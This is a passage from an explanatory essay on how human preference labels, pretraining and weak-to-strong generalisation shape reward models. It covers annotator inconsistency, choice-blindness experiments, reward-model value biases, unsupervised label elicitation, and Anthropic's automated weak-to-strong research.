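Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these effects in two datasets of human ratings. PRISM contains people's scores for answers from AI models, and PluriHarms contains their scores for how harmful various prompts are. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

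The second figure probably overstates the problem, because 392 of the 673 PluriHarms pairs came from prompts that differed in meaning, where the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher harm score. Among the 281 pairs with equivalent prompts, about 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30, which are still large shares. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

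In the PRISM dataset, a user wrote "Hello" and the AI greeted the user and offered to help. One annotator rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, an AI gave a neutral answer, which one annotator scored 87 and 54 on separate occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues class the first case as a non-attitude, because the greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. They class the second as a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

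The researchers examined 44 cases in which scores differed by at least 15 points even though the prompt, the answer and the AI model were identical. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% to be constructed preferences, 9% to be mistakes such as misreading, and the one remaining case to be a real but unsettled view. Because they selected the cases for these large differences, the percentages reflect their judgments about what causes contradictions and don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

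Inattention could also explain the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. The annotator may also have had no fixed idea of what a score of 50 meant, much as the business students had no fixed price for a keyboard. In that case, the annotator might still have preferred the greeting to an insult every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering the abstract questions on which Converse found non-attitudes.

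In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Noise that cancels out wouldn't do this. However, the link between consistency and higher scores may be partly mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

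They accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts can have a weak preference, and that a developer may reasonably train on it. They worry instead about variation that follows the wording or the order of the answers, and about variation that reflects no preference at all.

### Choices that people didn't notice had changed

Wu tested annotators using a method from psychology research on choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

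Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four trials, the next page showed the answer the person had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify choosing it. The participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

The justifications suggest that at least some of the people who didn't report a swap had a preference and remembered what they had liked. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, people didn't report a swap but gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. One praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the original choice. In 21% of trials the reasons fitted the answer that had been swapped in, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. AI models did most of this sorting, with a manual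 check, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Others may have had a real preference but forgotten which answer they had preferred, since the page showed only one answer and no label. Some may have noticed the swap and assumed it was a website error. The preference may also have been weak. To find out whether people had a preference at all, Wu would have to show them the same pair again, without a swap, and see whether they made the same choice. Wu lists this kind of test as future work.

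The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about preferences. A fifth of the justifications praised an answer the person had just rejected. OpenAI's contractors reportedly had to give reasons for their choices, but a developer who asks for reasons can't treat a fluent one as proof that the annotator had it in mind when choosing. According to earlier work that Wu cites, a swap can also create a preference, since people who wrongly believed they had chosen a face tended to favour it later.

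Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Nobody swaps the choices in ordinary annotation, so the 91% figure isn't an error rate for labels. Wu therefore ran a separate experiment, reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's public comparisons and training two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the results. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. The smaller model's accuracy at ranking pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

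The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this. Suppose annotators choose A 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If the developer randomly reverses a fifth of the labels, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 0.75. A still scores higher, so the ranking remains correct. Stable accuracy is partly a sign that random errors do limited harm. They do more harm when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of many answers. Wu tried this with up to 64 answers per prompt and found that the gain from selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew. With half the labels reversed, the selected answers were no better than random ones, although the reward model's scores kept rising.

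Constructed preferences are more dangerous than random reversals because they can all shift in the same direction. In the invented example with two wordings, the gap is +0.85 under one and −0.85 under the other, and more labels would only make each result more certain. In the closest test to this, Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, where people's preferences are probably weakest. This nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

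### Designing the question to get the answer

A developer can also influence annotators on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices follow the formula that the training algorithm assumes. Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination.

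Two formulas can rank such paths differently. Suppose one vehicle drives away from its destination for three moves and picks up a coin, while another drives towards its destination for three moves without reaching it. A formula that adds up points ranks the first higher, because it has −2 points so far and the second has −3. A formula that measures how good the decisions were ranks the second higher, because the detour loses far more points than the coin adds.

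Showing people either the sum of points or the decision quality for each path moved their choices towards the matching formula, in groups of about 40. Teaching people to calculate the quantity did the same, in groups of ten. When people moved to a new game, the training still worked for the sum of points but not for decision quality, perhaps because decision quality is tiring to work out. Changing only the question had small effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards the sum of points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to favour a third formula moved people towards the decision-quality formula instead.

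Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that their methods change only how people express their underlying goals, not the goals themselves. That is reasonable here because the researchers had told participants what everything was worth, so a better interface would measure existing preferences more accurately. For the 300-year career, there are no point values, and a designer who trains annotators to weigh the options in a certain way may be supplying the preference. The labels would look equally consistent whether the preference was measured or supplied. The study used grid games with small groups, so it doesn't show how easily an interface could change judgements about written answers.

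### Whether there is anything to extrapolate

These findings lead to an argument that some scores can't express anyone's preference, however well the reward model is trained:

1. To score an unseen output, a reward model predicts what annotators would say about it from what they said about other outputs.
2. The prediction expresses their preference only if there is a fact about which output they prefer, so that the score can be right or wrong about it.
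3. When a preference is constructed, different ways of asking lead to different answers, and no way of asking is the correct one.
4. There are then facts about how annotators would answer each version of the question, but no further fact about what they prefer.
5. The score therefore expresses their answer to the version the developer happened to use, and not a preference.

The third step, that there is no correct way to ask, is often wrong. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants ignored the possible loss when setting prices, and nine of the eleven interviewed changed an answer once they saw the problem. Their prices look more like miscalculations than a different preference. Voters who see both candidates learn that 1,000 jobs isn't many, so their comparison is better informed on that point. But the step seems right for the 300-year career. A researcher might ask annotators whether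 the law should force people out of jobs they do well, or whether a few people should block a post for two centuries. Each question draws attention to a real concern, and neither gives annotators information that the other leaves out.

The fourth step goes too far, because a preference can be partly settled. The business students had no exact price in mind for a bottle of wine, but nearly all valued the better wine more. An annotator with no settled view on career limits may still reject a recommendation that would let employers own their workers, however the question is worded. A reward model can extrapolate that judgement correctly or incorrectly.

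Many judgements are robust in this way. In PluriHarms, about 71% of the scores for equivalent prompts stayed within 15 points, and Ghafouri and colleagues think people probably have stable preferences in many comparisons where the responses clearly differ in quality. The argument therefore casts doubt on only part of what the reward model does, though nobody has measured how much. The doubtful cases are mostly questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where developers rely most on human judgement.

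Another reply is to accept that the answer depends on the procedure and define the preference by that procedure. A dive in a competition, for example, has no score apart from the one that judges award under the rules, but a forecaster can still predict that score well or badly. Similarly, if a developer fixed the wording, the time allowed and the information that annotators see, there would be a fact about what annotators would choose under those conditions, and the reward model could extrapolate to it.

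A stable procedure gives the score something to be accurate about, but that isn't enough to make the result worth following. A procedure that began with people's social security numbers would also give stable, orderly prices. The developer needs a reason to prefer one procedure to another. In the diving example, one reason is that the competitors accepted the rules in advance. Where reasonable procedures disagree, the score reflects both the annotators' concerns and the developer's choice of question.

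Developers could at least find out where this happens. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which costs much less than checking every label. A developer could also reword those items, switch the order of the answers, and let annotators say they have no preference. If annotators' answers agree across versions, the label is probably safe to extrapolate. If the answers differ as sharply as in the invented example, the developer can honestly report only a range from −0.85 to +0.85. A developer who had used only one wording would see a clear majority, and 90% of annotators would give the same answer a month later.

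## What the pretrained model adds to the labels

Suppose annotators prefer the short, firm letter about the boiler however the developer words the question. The developer then has a label worth extrapolating, but it doesn't show whether annotators preferred the letter for its brevity or its firmness, and it contains no information about letters of condolence. The reward model will score those letters too, and it mostly fills the gaps in the labels with what it learned in pretraining.

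Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training can recover the right probabilities for the pairs that the data compares. Their guarantee doesn't cover other pairs, even if the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices exactly and the data is unlimited. To predict preferences for those other pairs, a reward model needs some way of treating new answers as similar to old ones.

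### How one label moves the score of another letter

A reward model's extra layer calculates the score from the pretrained model's hidden representation, a long list of numbers that stands for the prompt and answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what a single label does to an answer outside the data. If an annotator chose A over B, and training adjusts only the extra layer, the score of a new answer C changes by:

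η × g × ⟨h(C), h(A) − h(B)⟩

h is the representation, η is the size of the training step, and g is the probability that the current scores gave to the wrong choice. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. C's score rises if its representation is more like A's than B's, and C's wording affects the change only through that representation.

Suppose two pretrained models each represent a letter with two numbers, one for brevity and one for firmness. The first model uses +2 or −2 for brevity and +1 or −1 for firmness, and the second uses +1 or −1 for brevity and +2 or −2 for firmness. An annotator chooses a short, firm letter about a boiler over a long, apologetic one. With η = 0.1 and g = 0.5, this label raises the score of a short, gentle condolence letter by 0.3 in the first model and lowers it by 0.3 in the second. The score of a long,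 stiff condolence letter changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the two condolence letters had equal scores before the update, the first reward model now scores the gentle letter higher and the second scores the stiff one higher.

In practice, training usually changes the deeper layers too, but Razin and colleagues found that the prediction still held. They trained small models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Ordinary reward models then ranked paraphrases of these answers correctly every time. Models that use the policy's own probabilities as the score, as direct preference optimisation does, ranked only about 2% of them correctly, because their scores depend more on the particular words.

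Even a small difference in pretraining can change a reward model's scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained each copy five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On data like their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and helpful dialogue. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often.

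### Love and freedom

Seeds produce scattered differences. Whole families of pretrained models also differ from one another in consistent ways, which include what they rank as valuable.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to examine a reward model without choosing the answers in advance. Ten leading public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each scored every token in their vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those based on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Google's Gemma scored 256,000. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same comparisons. The highest-scoring tokens were variants of "love" for the Gemma-based model and variants of "freedom" for the Llama-based one. Across all ten models, the choice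 of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how differently two reward models ranked the tokens.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and a dictionary that psychologists built to measure two broad kinds of concern. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friendship". On questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. The effects were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

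Among the ten top-scoring words, more were about communion than agency for both Gemma-based and Llama-based models, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. On average, Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves, before any reward training. The probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words as replies showed the same split, both in versions trained to follow instructions and in the original pretrained versions. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, training with a KL penalty can turn Gemma into Llama if the reward for each reply is proportional to:

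log(Llama's probability of the reply / Gemma's probability of the reply)

They weighted this by how likely the two models were to give each reply, so that words neither model would use didn't dominate. When they compared small versions of the two models, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap mostly grew with model size.

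### How many comparisons it takes to narrow the gap

Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same data and training settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing.

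They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the one based on Gemma. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not shrink during training and was still present with the largest amount of data.

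Other developers' Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method may have helped the gap persist, because it deliberately preserves the pretrained model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its leanings. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that when strong models were trained on a weaker model's preference labels, keeping their representations close to the pretrained ones improved their accuracy on other preference datasets. A developer who does this to handle new cases better probably also preserves the pretrained model's preference for "freedom" or "love".

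These experiments are limited because almost all the answers were one word long, the models in the controlled runs were small, and those runs tracked only agency and communion. The earlier search did find similar patterns in replies of several tokens. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores for full-length answers that eight language models wrote to 977 prompts. It found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, whatever preference data they were trained on. A policy often starts from the same kind of pretrained model as its reward model, so some of its score may come from that shared origin.

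The one-word question is also an odd test of a reward model, because most people have no settled view on whether love is greater than freedom. Scoring either word higher therefore doesn't misrepresent what annotators want. But the model has to score one higher, and the experiments show where that preference comes from.

### Telling someone about a bad cake

A reward model's leanings matter only if they survive into the policy that answers users. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, measured policies directly, with a task from research on politeness. Someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The speaker chooses among eight replies, made of four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". Psychologists explain people's choices with a weighted sum:

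value of a reply = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation

The last term is the value of seeming to be a certain kind of speaker, such as an honest one. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights for policies trained in eight ways, using every combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters), two preference datasets and two training methods.

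As expected, the models put more weight on kindness when trained on Anthropic's public comparisons, which emphasise harmlessness, than when trained on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. But under both datasets and both methods, Qwen put more weight on information and less on self-presentation than Llama did. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the two models' weightings didn't converge afterwards.

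As a partial exception, all four policies trained by reinforcement learning ended up with a similar value for one other quantity, the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. This may be because they used the same reward model. Each policy also went through its preference data only once, so longer training might have brought the policies closer together. For now, the evidence from both studies is that comparisons push a model away from its starting point but don't determine where it ends up.

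### Labels without annotators

If the pretrained model supplies so much, a developer might try leaving out the annotators. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that predict one another and don't conflict:

1. The developer describes the judgement in words, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and collects examples without labels.
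2. The algorithm gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
3. It picks another example, shows the pretrained model the examples labelled so far, and takes the label that the model finds most probable.
4. If two labels conflict, for instance because A beats B in one and B beats A in the other, it switches to the consistent combination with the best total score.
5. It keeps the new label if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the label only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.
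6. It repeats this, sometimes revising earlier labels, and the developer then trains a model on the result.

The total score is α × (the sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (the number of conflicts), where α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose a model scores the labels on two comparisons, each marking which option is "more harmless": honesty or lying, and writing correct code or cheating on the tests. The score is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each label given the other. If the labels favour honesty and correct code, and each has a probability of 0.9, the score is 2 × ln 0.9 = −0.21. If they favour honesty and cheating, each label makes the other unlikely, and at 0.1 each the score is −4.61. Labels favouring lying and cheating also fit together, because they reverse both labels in the first pair. They score lower than the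 first pair, −1.02 at 0.6 each, only because the model has learned how people use the word "harmless".

A Llama model trained on ICM's labels agreed with the majority of four human judges on 68.0% of pairs of AI answers, compared with 65.5% when it was trained on labels from single annotators. On questions about common misconceptions and on checking mathematical solutions, ICM's accuracy was within about a percentage point of the accuracy from training on the correct answers. The researchers found these results suspiciously good, so they repeated the work with the true labels removed from the files, and one of them reproduced it with separate code.

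They also trained two assistants from Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. One learned from a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons that ICM had labelled, and the other from a reward model trained on production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. However, the scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, so they don't directly measure how well either assistant would satisfy people.

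When Wen and colleagues tested the reward models themselves on a public benchmark, the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. The model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% on two difficult parts of the benchmark, where most of the reward models were close to chance. A Sonnet reward model trained on only 512 human labels was 6% behind the one trained on ICM's labels.

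### Moral judgements without moral teaching

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral questions, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowd workers, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, matching or beating models trained on human labels.

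Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, depended on the kind of question. For the smallest Llama model, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense cases, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian ones, which involve choosing the more pleasant of two experiences. A third test covered whether 213 groups of people, such as refugees and Republicans, have various human rights. The pretrained models gave the wrong answer in 12.0% of cases and their chatbot versions in 9.9%, compared with 4.1% for ICM.

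Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model on Norm Bank without human labels. Its accuracy was 71–75%, close to that of the version trained on human labels. A policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against a policy trained with the human-label version.

"Accurate" here means agreeing with crowd workers, who for ETHICS lived in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The benchmark excludes ambiguous items, so the high scores concern questions on which those people already agreed. The scores don't indicate how the model would judge cases where people have no settled view.

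### Where the judgement came from

The pretrained model may already contain much of what human labels would teach, which would explain these results, but it can't contain all of it. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the pretrained model connects good poetry with the sun. People can communicate a taste like that only through labels. The Sonnet reward model also learned something from the 5,000 human labels that ICM had missed.

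Redundancy is more plausible for qualities that the pretrained model already represents prominently, such as truthfulness. Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and models trained on them did markedly worse than models trained on ICM's labels. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same with opinion surveys. This suggests that labels for such qualities work partly by indicating a concept the model has already learned, and that random errors make that concept harder to identify.

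The model may have learned the concept from text that people wrote, which it saw in pretraining. Some ETHICS cases come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly, and most language models were very probably trained on similar arguments. On this view, ICM relies on millions of writers instead of a few hundred annotators, and none of those writers were asked to judge an AI system. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) is consistent with this view. It proves that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that produced the data, and it describes the whole pipeline, including pretraining, as semi-supervised.

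If a pretrained model learns people's judgement from text, it should learn some people's judgement better than others', since some people write far more of the text. The evidence from opinion surveys is mixed. Across countries, ICM predicted people's answers as well as real survey labels did (71.7% against 71.2%). It improved predictions a lot for Turkey and Jordan, but not significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. It isn't obvious that Jordanians are better represented in training text than Brazilians.

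The remaining possibility is that the model's own regularities have replaced human judgement. The best evidence for this is Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of seeds, in which five models that learned from the same text disagreed about which answer was best. The contrast between "love" and "freedom" is harder to interpret. Meta and Google may have used different text, in which case each word reflects a different set of writers, or the difference may have come from how they trained their models.

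Four experiments would help separate these explanations. To test for redundancy, a developer could add human labels to a reward model trained without them, and ask new people to judge whether its choices improve. To test whether the judgement came from text, researchers could pretrain two models, leaving the relevant discussions out of one, and see whether that one agrees with people less. They could also ask a model about matters on which public opinion has changed since the text was collected, where a judgement learned from text should be out of date. Finally, they could pretrain several models on exactly the same text with different seeds and apply ICM to each. Judgements that differ between seeds would probably be idiosyncrasies of a model, because those learned from the text should mostly stay the same. Eisenstein and colleagues came close to this last test, but their seeds also changed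 the sample of text, and their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters and had all learned from labels.

Annotators would approve the payroll program despite its overtime fault, so agreement with them is the wrong standard for judging it. A pretrained model that disagrees with them may serve them better in this case. Wen and colleagues give an example in which the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while ICM was right about 80% of the time, as often as a model trained on the true answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods like ICM on harder problems, including sets of questions that mix factual and normative claims.

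ICM would still return consistent labels for the 300-year career, because it searches for labels that fit together, whether or not people have a view. Like the business students' prices for keyboards and wine, the labels could be consistent and still depend on an arbitrary starting point. If different seeds produced coherent labels but opposite recommendations, the developer would know that the recommendations came from the model. If every seed led to the same recommendation, it might reflect something people had written about work and fairness in lives of ordinary length, and the developer would still have to decide whether that applies to a life of 300 years.

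## Training on easy judgements and relying on hard ones

Annotators who miss the overtime fault in a payroll program several thousand lines long would probably catch it in a thirty-line one. A developer could therefore collect labels only on short programs and hope that the reward model learns to prefer programs that pay people correctly. The model might then give the long program a lower score for a fault that no annotator found.

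Labels on short programs also fit the rule "prefer programs in which an annotator would find no fault." The labels can't settle whether a model learns this rule, as a human simulator would, or learns to prefer programs that work, as a direct translator would. The hope is that pretraining favors the second. A model pretrained on a lot of code may represent whether a program works more prominently than what a few annotators would notice, and a little training may be enough to make the model judge by it.

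*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes easy-to-hard from weak-to-strong generalisation. In the first, a model learns from reliable labels on easy cases and then judges hard ones. In the second, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, and outperforms the supervisor. For payroll software, an easy-to-hard approach would use correct labels on short programs, while a weak-to-strong approach would use labels on long programs from annotators who often miss faults. Neither approach gives the annotators any help. The LessWrong post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* treats strengthening the overseer as a separate approach to the same problem.

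### How much of the gap a student closes

Weak-to-strong experiments usually put a small AI model in the annotators' place. The researchers train this supervisor on right answers and have it label new examples. They then train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone. A second copy of the larger model learns from the right answers and serves as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

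PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor exactly scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from the right answers scores 1. The ratio means little when the supervisor and the ceiling are almost equally accurate. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, one student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap because the gap was so small.

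Researchers at OpenAI introduced the measure in 2023, in work published the next year as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024). Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task:

| Task | What counted as right | Share of the gap recovered with plain training |
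|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | The benchmark's answer | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | The answer people had preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

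Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but they did worst at predicting people's preferences between answers. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent such comparisons prominently. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. On the language benchmarks, rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels, produced a much larger improvement. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%.

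The research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with openly available models and found that students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Its explanation is that the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule than for the right one, since the supervisor produced them, but the student starts out leaning towards the right one. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore depends on the student not fitting its labels too well. In the payroll example, training penalises the student less if it copies the annotators' mistake. Its initial leaning towards the right rule would have to outweigh that, and may not if training continues for long. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their supervisors' errors, and that stopping training early helped significantly, though they used the right answers to choose when to stop.

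### Marking hard mathematics after learning on easy mathematics

Sun and colleagues used competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Their models were given questions and solutions for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The researchers expected that recognising a good solution to a hard problem would be easier for a model than writing one, so they trained reward models on the easy problems and used them to score solutions to the hard ones. Some of these reward models scored each step of a solution as well as its final answer.

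This worked well for choosing among solutions. The policy wrote many solutions to each problem, and each final answer received the combined score of the solutions that reached it. The improvement over taking the most common answer was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a model of 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% on a test covering all five levels. Similar training on introductory programming problems helped with harder ones. When a reward model picked the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7%.

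Training a policy against such a reward model helped mainly on easy problems. The best 7-billion-parameter policy solved 34.0% of the 500 test problems, up from 28.8%, and beat an earlier model trained on all five levels, which had solved 33.0%. But accuracy on the hard problems, levels 4 and 5, rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, and about 23 of the 26 additional problems the policy solved were easy.

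Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because a hard solution is often a long chain of steps, many of which resemble steps in easier solutions. McFadden's new train similarly combined familiar amounts of walking, waiting and expense. The overtime fault might also be a single line that an annotator would recognise as wrong in a short program. But it might instead come from two parts of the program that work correctly alone and fail together, and short programs would contain few examples of that.

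Studies of other subjects disagree about how far easy training carries. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) covered questions from third-grade science to university level and called easy-to-hard generalisation "surprisingly strong". Labels on hard questions are expensive and contain more errors, so easy ones can be the better purchase even for a developer who cares only about hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using the same logistic function as reward models do:

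P(correct answer) = σ(model's ability − question's difficulty)

In one study, researchers divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and at more distant levels it was sometimes worse than no training. These results don't contradict what Sun and colleagues found for reward models, because each level contained only about 75 to 1,200 questions and the models learned to answer questions rather than score answers.

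Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for AI models. The number of steps in a solution was moderately correlated with difficulty for AI in one set of mathematics problems (0.49) but not in another (−0.08). This is partly reassuring about outputs that people can't judge, because a case that annotators can't judge may still be easy for a model. But a developer can't assume that a case slightly too hard for annotators is only slightly harder for the model than its training data.

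For preferences, switching to a different dataset seems to hurt performance more than errors in the labels do. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, student models trained on weak labels from one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and were tested on others about the same quality. With plain training, they fell about 1 percentage point short of the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on and 6.4 points short on the others. Training on the original labels would have removed only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The datasets differed in their prompts, answer styles and how people had labelled them, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

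### Nine AI researchers and a scoring server

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems had found much better weak-to-strong methods than people had. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small open models, a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about preferences between chatbot answers, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results, and recovered 0.97 of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

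One of their methods builds the kind of error model that ordinary preference training lacks. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong in different kinds of case, and combines this with the pretrained student's own opinion. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer B, in a kind of case where it is wrong 40% of the time, and the student gives A a 70% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is:

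(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The student therefore trains on a label that leans towards A, although the supervisor's label leans towards B. If the student had started at 50%, favouring neither answer, the combined label would be 0.4 and would still lean towards B. The method can only correct a label when the pretrained model already favours an answer.

The methods transferred to other material with mixed success. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on coding. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and helpfulness data, the method tested improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes that method as the most effective one, but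 the technical account identifies it as the error-model method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant gain to the pretrained model's judgements of which answer was better, which were too weak to correct the labels. They had elicited these judgements in only one simple way, so a better way might still work.

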